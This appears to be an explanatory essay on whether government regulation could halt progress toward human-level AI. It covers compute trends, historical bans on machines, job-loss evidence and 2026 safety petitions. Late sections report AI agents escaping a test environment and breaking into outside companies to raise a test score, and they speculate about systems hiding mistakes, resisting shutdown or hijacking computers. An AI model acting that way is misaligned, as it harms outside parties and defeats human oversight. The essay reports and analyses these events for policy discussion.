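# Government regulation as a possible cause of a halt in progress toward human-level AI

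## What would count as a halt, and what could cause one

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Expert forecasts of its arrival range from a few years to many decades away. Frontier developers, the companies and state programmes that train the most capable models of their time, are openly trying to build it. Their progress could stop for three broad reasons. In a regulatory halt, governments forbid the work or restrict it so heavily that progress stops. In a technical stall, more computing, data and research stop producing better systems or become impossible to supply. In an economic stall, investors and customers stop paying for further development.

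A halt, in the strict sense, means that the most capable AI systems anywhere in the world stop improving for at least several years. A six-month pause would not count, nor would a stop among American developers while Chinese ones moved ahead. The stop has to last for years because a shorter one could not be distinguished from a gap between releases. Unless a restriction also stopped construction, data centres already being built would still open, and developers would still release models they had trained earlier. A gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field.

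### What AI progress runs on

Developers use three inputs to make models more capable. Compute is the computation used to train, test and run a model, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which achieve the same capability with less compute. Data is the material a model learns from, such as text, images and code.

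Compute is the easiest of these to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, about ten-thousand-fold in all, and describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has lately risen about 1.5-fold a year, which together give roughly fivefold growth. If spending on training stayed level, cheaper chips alone would take about four years to deliver the increase in compute that developers now get in one.

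Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because companies keep many of their methods secret, but prices give a rough idea. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips can account for only a small part of this fall. As for data, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found in its 2026 AI Index that synthetic data (material that models generate to train other models) still does not replace real data in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Careful data selection helps, though. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers pruned and curated its training data.

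Compute is the easiest input for a government to control if it wants to halt progress toward human-level AI. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* describes chips as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that officials can find them, deny them to a particular user and count them. Officials can do none of this with an idea for a better training method. Copyright and privacy law also give them some control over data.

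An economic stall would also reduce compute first, because compute makes up most of AI companies' expenses, by Epoch AI's estimate. That spending is vulnerable to a loss of funding. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. But installed chips would remain, and researchers could still pursue cheaper ideas. In a technical stall, funding may continue and compute may keep growing while each addition yields less progress. Alternatively, one input, perhaps data or electricity, may run short and the others cannot make up for it.

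The causes can overlap. A law that blocks sales also removes the revenue that would have paid for the next model, so a historian could reasonably attribute the resulting halt to either regulation or economics.

### Bans, slowdowns and halts

People who talk about "stopping AI" may mean a ban on releasing a model, a ban on training one, a slowdown in progress, or a halt. Any one of these can happen without the others.

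A ban on releasing a model to the public still lets its developer use it in-house, including to help design its successor, so capability may keep rising without outsiders seeing it. Such a ban might barely slow progress at a developer with large cash reserves, but it could put one that depends on subscription revenue out of business.

A ban on training stops developers from making new models, usually those that need more than a set amount of compute, but leaves existing models in use. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A law that capped training runs at that amount would stop larger runs in its territory, but developers there could still improve their methods under the cap, and developers elsewhere could exceed it. Whether the ban amounts to a halt depends on how much of the world it covers and how heavily progress relies on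 ever-larger runs.

A slowdown is continued growth at a lower rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. For models without that ability, the index rose by 6 points a year. A fall from 14 back to 6 would probably feel like a crisis inside the industry, but it would still be a slowdown. A slowdown mostly delays progress. If training compute grew by 2.5 times a year instead of five, a hundredfold increase would take five years rather than just under three.

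### Where human level lies

Whether a government restriction would block progress toward human-level AI depends on which systems it covers. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a ban on research into more capable AI that would leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars running. This would freeze capability at roughly its current level. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a narrower ban, on developing AI that clearly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every domain. Read literally, it would permit AI that only equals them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026, names superintelligence in its title but also covers less capable "precursor" systems.

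Any such line needs a test, and in 2026 the same model fell on opposite sides under different tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-open problems in the field. In November, a new test called ShellBench gave GPT-6 Astra and eleven other models everyday assistant tasks, such as reconciling expenses, answering long email threads, booking venues and sorting files. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra came first, finishing 62.5% of the tasks. The workspaces were deliberately messy, and some contained planted malicious instructions, which made the tasks harder than they sound. Still, Epoch AI got a similar result the same month when it tried six models, including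 the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work and found that none met its standard for an employee.

Researchers call this mixture of powerful abilities and basic blunders "jagged intelligence". *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates it with a small language model trained to solve a sliding-tile puzzle. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, people can disagree about whether it has already reached human level. The newsletter Latent Space reported from the GPT-6 Astra launch that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believed AGI (artificial general intelligence, the industry's usual name for AI at about human level) had arrived. If human level means matching skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, the ShellBench and Epoch results are evidence against his view. If Brockman's definition is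 right, governments can no longer halt progress toward human-level AI, only progress beyond it.

High scores also make a halt harder to recognise. If a model scores 98% on a test, a far better successor could get almost the same score.

### Defeaters, speed bumps and the completion conjecture

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) examines the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on. David Chalmers restated the argument in three steps. First there will be AI, by which he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, a lower bar than matching skilled people. Then there will be AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and then AI++, at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualified each step with the words "absent defeaters", meaning unless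 something prevents it.

He defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters include disasters, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously; disinclination, where people lose the wish to build such machines; and active prevention, where someone stops them "by legal, financial, and military means". A halt caused by regulation is a form of active prevention.

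Chalmers classified inability separately, under structural obstacles, and thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of these. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to an increase of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total increase never gets much past 20%, so this is a simple example of a technical stall. An economic stall is harder to classify in his scheme, because he counted a shortage of financial resources among unfavourable circumstances, alongside disasters, but investors who have lost interest seem closer to disinclination.

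Chalmers thought disinclination and prevention were the most likely defeaters, but he found it far from obvious that any defeater would occur. He was also unsure that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try prevention, because stopping would only raise the chance that a foreign power got there first. A seminar discussion is weak evidence about what a government would do under pressure. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, so a regulatory halt of ten or even thirty years would not contradict his conclusion.

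In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon list "speed bumps" on the way to AI. These include an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination, including active prevention. The change of metaphor matters because a speed bump slows progress without ending it.

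Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, had already given a general reason to think of a halt as a delay. His technological completion conjecture holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give it, provided scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. This condition applies to development as a whole, so it still holds if governments ban only AI research. The conjecture then implies that humanity will obtain the capability anyway, either by an indirect route or because general advances make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

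Cheaper chips could make a ban harder to enforce. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, Epoch AI's current figure, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost under 20 million in ten years, even without better methods. Enforcers would then have far more potential developers to watch. Costs would fall more slowly if the ban also held back chipmaking.

Bostrom offered this as a conjecture and described two ways it could fail. Some capability might be too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though science continues. A permanent government ban on advanced AI would be an example of the second. The conjecture also includes no dates, so someone can accept it in full and still expect a fifty-year halt.

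### Whether AI research is too easy to hide

Early legal writers on AI disagreed about whether governments could enforce a ban. McGinnis (2010) argued in *Accelerating AI* that they could not. He reasoned that a nuclear bomb requires substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas many routes lead to strong AI, and "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." Inspectors therefore could not verify a treaty abroad, and a state would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents, because the results might be so lucrative. This argument suited a time when the missing piece seemed to be an idea, which a government cannot inspect. Chalmers, writing in the same year, thought that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

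Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, accepted much of this. Anyone with a personal computer and an internet connection could contribute to an AI project, so McGinnis had, if anything, overstated the resources needed, and firms could move work offshore if rules at home became too intrusive. But Scherer doubted that the most significant advances would come from people working in garages. Large companies had the money, staff and economies of scale, and Google had just spent $500 million on the British laboratory DeepMind. He wrote that their advantage would be greatest if computing power turned out to be crucial. Only governments and large corporations might then be able to build strong AI for many years. Scherer wanted certification and liability rules rather than a ban, but a ban would also depend on regulators being able to see who was developing AI.

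Computing power did turn out to be crucial. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which, as GovAI points out, nobody can acquire or use without being noticed. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months, reaching the equivalent of 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, by November 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A regulator who wanted to stop frontier training could therefore start with a small number of companies and sites.

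That answers McGinnis for today's frontier systems, but less well for systems behind the frontier, because the hardware needed for any given capability gets smaller and easier to hide as methods improve and chips get cheaper. His point about rivalry between states doesn't depend on concealment, since a government that wants AI for military advantage can build its data centres openly and refuse to stop.

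Regulation might also come too late. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a wiki entry on the early debate, summarises a 2012 argument by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt that governments might not act until a "Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes it clear to the public and policymakers that human-level AI is possible. Human-level AI might then follow quickly, while negotiating a new kind of arms-control treaty would take considerably longer. Large data centres make this somewhat less of a problem, because a government that knows where they are can order a stop at home without waiting for a treaty.

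## Job losses as a motive for restricting AI

Job losses could lead to a halt only if several things happened in turn. AI would have to put many people out of work or keep them from finding it, and they would have to blame AI rather than interest rates or their employer. They would then need enough votes or bargaining power to make a government act. Finally, the law would have to restrict the companies that train frontier models, although most job-protection laws apply to the firms that use them. As of late 2026, there is some evidence that AI is reducing employment, but very little that governments are responding with laws that restrict the companies training frontier models.

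### Evidence of displacement in 2026

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report that put the shortfall in US white-collar jobs at 1.5 million. The report came from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, and compared that with the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

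The gap between the trend line and the actual figures doesn't show that AI caused the decline. The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The decline started in April 2023, only five months after the release of ChatGPT, so it probably began for other reasons, even if AI has since prolonged it.

A better-designed study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Their August summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reported that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, compared with 15% a year earlier. The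 researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread displacement in the economy as a whole. The gap for young workers remained when they left out technology firms and controlled for exposure to interest-rate rises. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of the divergence began before people used AI widely. The study is fairly good evidence that AI is hurting some young workers, but only weak evidence about how many.

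Other studies have found different effects. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, and Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, attributes this to longer job searches rather than faster job loss. Yet Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people outside the official rate who said they wanted a job. These results may be compatible, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed. The Stanford results are harder to reconcile with those of Edlich and Slok (2026), who found in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, that real wage growth in exposed occupations declined by 6.7%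 with no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford team found the effect mainly in employment and not in base pay.

Call centres are the clearest case of a whole occupation in decline. In October, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, but Revelio Labs did not separate AI's effect from that of other cost-cutting.

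Call-centre employment has so far grown in the Philippines, where the industry is a major employer. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist JC Punongbayan, cites industry figures showing that contact centres and related businesses added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Both sets of figures can be right if companies cut staff in rich countries and move some of the remaining work abroad. AI may even help them move it. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade across countries when language is less of a barrier. Americans who lose call-centre jobs may therefore have reason to blame both AI and offshoring.

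If AI reduces employment mainly by reducing hiring, opposition will be harder to organise than if it causes mass layoffs. A mass layoff has a date, an employer and a list of affected workers, and often a union to object. People who were never hired have none of these, and many will not know whether AI played a part.

### What voters say they want

Public opinion on AI has changed faster than the labour market. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll published in October by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The poll found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's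 workers. Only about half said this about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

These majorities are large, but respondents could call every goal very important, and most also rated economic growth highly. "Protecting workers" might mean a ban, a tax or a retraining course. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll more relevant to a halt, in which Americans were concerned that AI may take jobs and wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

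In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought Republicans or Democrats had an advantage on the issue. A politician from either party could win votes by supporting restrictions. So far, though, the polls mostly show that a restriction would be popular, not that voters would punish a government for failing to pass one.

### When rulers blocked machines

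The Oxford economist and economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that governments once routinely blocked labour-saving machines. Rulers gained little from higher output and feared riots by displaced craftsmen, so they often sided with the craftsmen. An English statute of 1551 prohibited gig mills, machines that raised the nap on cloth. In 1589 Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting machine, reportedly because it would turn her subjects into beggars. In the seventeenth century several European cities banned the ribbon loom, which let one weaver make many ribbons at once.

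In Frey's account, Britain stopped blocking machines that threatened jobs because merchants and manufacturers who profited from machines gained influence in Parliament, while the craft guilds lost theirs. Competition between states also made it more dangerous to fall behind a foreign rival than to face unrest at home. When the Luddites smashed textile machinery from 1811, the government sent about 12,000 troops against them and made frame-breaking a capital crime. Few of those workers could vote. Frey worries that today's workers, who can, will use the vote against automation if it leaves them worse off for long enough.

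Other economic historians give political resistance a smaller role. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), argues that Britain mechanised first because its wages were high and its coal was cheap, so machines that paid for themselves there would have lost money elsewhere. If he's right, many places without machines would have lacked them even without political resistance. S. R. Epstein argued in a 1998 article that craft guilds did more to spread technical skill than to suppress it. Lee's case is also weaker than it first appears, because the queen denied him a monopoly but did not ban his machine. He took it to France, and after his death framework knitting grew into a substantial English industry.

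Both reasons Frey gives for Britain's change of policy apply to frontier AI today. Its developers are rich and well connected, and Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Universal suffrage, however, makes restrictions more likely, because workers who fear losing their jobs can vote. Judging by Frey's history, job-protection laws are quite likely and a ban on frontier training is rather less likely, because a government can protect a particular occupation at home without weakening itself much against a foreign rival.

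### What organised workers can win

American dockworkers show that a well-placed group can still win limits on automation. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days and shut container ports from Maine to Texas. The six-year contract its members ratified in February 2025 kept a ban on fully automated equipment and required employers to add union workers when they introduced certain semi-automated cranes. Trump had publicly backed the union's position on automation a few weeks before the two sides reached a deal.

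The dockworkers had a strong union and control of a bottleneck. Call-centre staff have much less of either, because an employer can move their work to another country. The contract also binds only the ports that signed it, so manufacturers can keep improving automated cranes and selling them to Rotterdam or Shanghai. Hollywood writers won similar protection in 2023, when studios agreed not to require them to use AI tools. That agreement did not bind the companies that build the tools.

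### Job-related measures in 2025 and 2026

Governments have begun to respond, mostly with rules about how employers use AI. The selected measures below are all from the United States except the last, which is from China.

| Measure | Stage | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| New York's mass-layoff notice | In use since March 2025 | No use of AI; employers must state whether automation contributed to the layoffs |
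| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, US Senate | Introduced November 2025 | No use of AI; large companies would report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act, US Congress | Introduced 2025 | Offshoring and undisclosed AI; callers could ask for a person in the US |
| Illinois law on psychotherapy | Enacted August 2025 | AI that provides therapy in place of a licensed professional |
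| Illinois law on community colleges | Enacted August 2025 | AI as the only instructor on a course |
| California's "No Robo Bosses" bill | Vetoed October 2025 | Dismissal or discipline by software alone |
| "Robot tax", in a report by Senate Democratic staff | Proposed October 2025 | Replacement of workers, by making it more expensive |
| Beijing labour arbitration ruling | Published December 2025 | Dismissal on the ground that AI has taken over the job |

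The Beijing ruling probably gives an individual employee the strongest protection of anything in the table. It concerned a man who collected map data by hand until his company switched to AI and abolished his post. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in objective circumstances, but the arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own choice and did not count as such a change. They held that the company should first have tried to retrain or reassign him.

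Even so, such a rule protects people who already have jobs but does little about the displacement that economists are finding, since the American evidence suggests that employers are not filling posts. A company can obey the ruling, keep its present staff and use AI to do the work of the people it would otherwise have hired. Strict limits on dismissal might even make it more cautious about hiring.

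### Would such laws halt progress?

The measures in the table would almost certainly not halt progress toward human-level AI on their own. None of them restricts the training of a model or would stop a frontier developer from using AI in its own research. Disclosure rules produce statistics that might strengthen a later case for restriction, but they do not restrict the technology. Reserving therapy or teaching for humans closes only one market to AI. Laws would have to close a great many markets, in several large economies, before they threatened the funding of the next model.

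Job-protection laws could still affect frontier AI development by reducing developers' revenue. A high tax on automation, or a general rule against replacing staff with AI, would reduce what customers are willing to pay, leaving developers less to spend on compute. Investors might also invest less if they expected such laws. But the tax would have to be severe, and a government that relied on it to pay for benefits would have a reason to keep the industry growing.

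The more plausible route is a coalition of people worried about jobs and people worried about superintelligence. Far more people fear for their jobs than have studied the risks of superintelligence, and the AP-NORC figures suggest that the two concerns now have about equal support. Senator Bernie Sanders released the staff report that proposed the robot tax and warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Two months later he called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would restrict compute directly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes public hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI.

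Concern about job losses would then win votes for a law whose text dealt with something else. Amodei's own proposals would let the government block a dangerous model, but only over cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that makes those risks worse, not over unemployment. A coalition could also split if Congress offered workers a generous settlement, because many workers do not object to more capable AI as long as they keep their incomes.

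### Compensation instead of restriction

A government that wants both AI and social peace can try to compensate workers for the harm. Amodei suggests training grants, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add long-term income support such as a universal basic income, financed by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells AI and so has a commercial interest in governments taking this approach, but the economics are reasonable, because if AI raises output enough to displace workers on a large scale, there should be more money to compensate them.

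Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, objects to relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would spend the revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in care, education and public services, so that workers keep the bargaining power of a tight labour market. His plan would be another way to relieve the pressure to restrict AI.

Compensation has persuaded workers to accept automation before. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast accepted new cargo-handling machinery in return for an employer-financed fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. But those employers knew which workers would lose out and could negotiate with their union. The people who lose out because of AI include young people whom no firm has yet employed, and nobody can bargain for them in the same way.

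Retraining also has limits. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (with a range of six to 16 million) may need to move to new ones over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Revelio Labs' data from middle-income countries give an idea of what happens to workers who get little help. Of the call-centre workers who moved to other jobs, 10.8% reached better-paid roles in technical support, customer success, or software and data, while half went into other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. AI may also remove jobs that help workers move into better-paid ones. In testimony to the US Senate's labour committee, Heck pointed out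 that secretarial, bookkeeping and customer-service jobs have led to higher-paid work, and that much of the work in them is easy to automate.

Help for displaced workers may also come too late. The United States created a programme in 1962 for workers displaced by imports, but Congress let its authority lapse in 2022. Restrictions can be just as slow. American factory towns suffered badly from Chinese competition after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but the United States did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018. If AI displaced workers on that scale and the government took as long to respond, developers would have many years to continue their work before restrictions took effect.

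The motive to restrict AI because of job losses grows as AI becomes able to do more people's work, so it may be strongest when AI is already close to human level. This is the main weakness in the case for a halt driven by job losses. For a halt to happen earlier, voters would have to act on the losses they expect or have another reason to want it.

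## Fear of superhuman AI as a motive for restricting it

Fear of superhuman AI could also lead governments to restrict it, because people who expect humanity to lose control of such systems want governments to act before anyone builds them. But governments would have to give up something valuable because of a prediction that few of them took seriously until 2026.

### Why people ask for a stop

The argument begins with what AI researchers now call recursive self-improvement, a process Good described in 1965. Human researchers take time to think, write code and run experiments, so months usually pass between one frontier model and the next. Outsiders use those months to test the new model and fix the software it can break into. If AI did all the research, the gaps would shrink. The economist Samuel Hammond expects an improvement as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which used to take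 three to six months, at least every 24 hours. Mowshowitz quotes this forecast in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and thinks humanity would probably not survive such rapid progress.

Hammond also fitted a line to past release dates and projected about one new frontier model a day by January 2027. Public releases have been far less frequent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Hammond suspected that companies would keep such models private, so public release dates can't refute his forecast, but a forecast that outsiders can't check is a weak basis for a law. However, the argument doesn't depend on his numbers. It requires only that capability grow faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

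Developers can't yet rely on their systems to do what people intend, which makes fast progress more worrying. A system far more capable than its overseers might hide its mistakes or resist attempts to switch it off.

Many people who accept this argument work for AI companies, and they say competition keeps them from acting on it. A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to rivals, who may build the dangerous system anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names this problem in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing no matter what the others do, even though all would be better off if they all stopped. Companies in that position need someone to restrain them all at once, which is why people who worry about the technology call on governments to act.

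Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the situation is now so dangerous that it is rational for a company to stop even if the others don't, and that one company's stopping would make it easier for others to follow. His conclusion depends on the size of the risk. A company that would lose a third of its value by stopping has reason to continue if continuing adds a one-in-ten chance of ruin, but reason to stop if it adds a one-in-two chance. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving but was less sure than he had been two weeks before.

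Fear has also led people to build AI. Goertzel (2026) recalls in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* alarmed Elon Musk, who then set out to build such a system himself. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic also thought the technology was dangerous and wanted careful people to develop it. Governments may reason in the same way. The first government to fear nuclear weapons built them, and Senator Bernie Sanders has quoted the head of the CIA as calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

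### From an open letter to a petition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, among them Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. No major laboratory paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it proposed no specific measures.

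The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 was much more demanding. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the earlier one-sentence statement, reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. The chief executives of the leading developers did not sign.

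On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's in-house institute, the Anthropic Institute, published a report on recursive self-improvement. According to Axios, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

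On 21 July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company temporarily paused its model training. Anthropic and Meta then reviewed their records and reported escapes of their own.

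A week later, employees of the frontier companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 early signatories included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI research. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down in case it ever became necessary, though they did not yet ask anyone to do so.

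The petitioners therefore wanted far less than the signatories of 2023 or 2025. Dean Ball, a policy writer who says he signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Such a policy would prevent a sudden acceleration without slowing progress from its current rate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, turned the petition into 23 policy recommendations. One was to prepare ways of verifying restraint together with China, and another was for Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in America.

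In August Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand an immediate pause. He quoted promises their companies had made in 2023 and 2025 to stop development if they could not control a dangerous model. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post, which by then had 172 million views.

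### Amodei's essay and the replies

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive joined the call for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the July incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

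Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
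- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and to verify them.

For the second step he preferred checkpoints based on what a model can do. A model able to break out of common test environments, for example, would need certified safety properties before release. He thought companies could get around limits on training compute more easily than capability checkpoints.

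Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, summarises how Amodei ranked four possible agreements with China. He thought a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was feasible. He thought a global standards body could test models before release, but that it would be hard to give it any power over those who failed. He considered a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, barely possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon. He also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and he wanted to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips from China.

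Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, thus put a halt last. In his November sequel he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, quotes and disputes this passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate with China. In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. That is compatible with Amodei's earlier remarks, since he doubts that anyone can meet the condition soon.

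Amodei's main competitors responded within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right", that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them committed that day to a particular rate of progress.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier. In 2025 he had said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that developers make a technology safe by working on it in the open. Nvidia sells most of the chips that frontier developers use, so a slowdown would probably cost it a great deal. Huang's view therefore warrants some caution, as does Amodei's, given Anthropic's position in the market.

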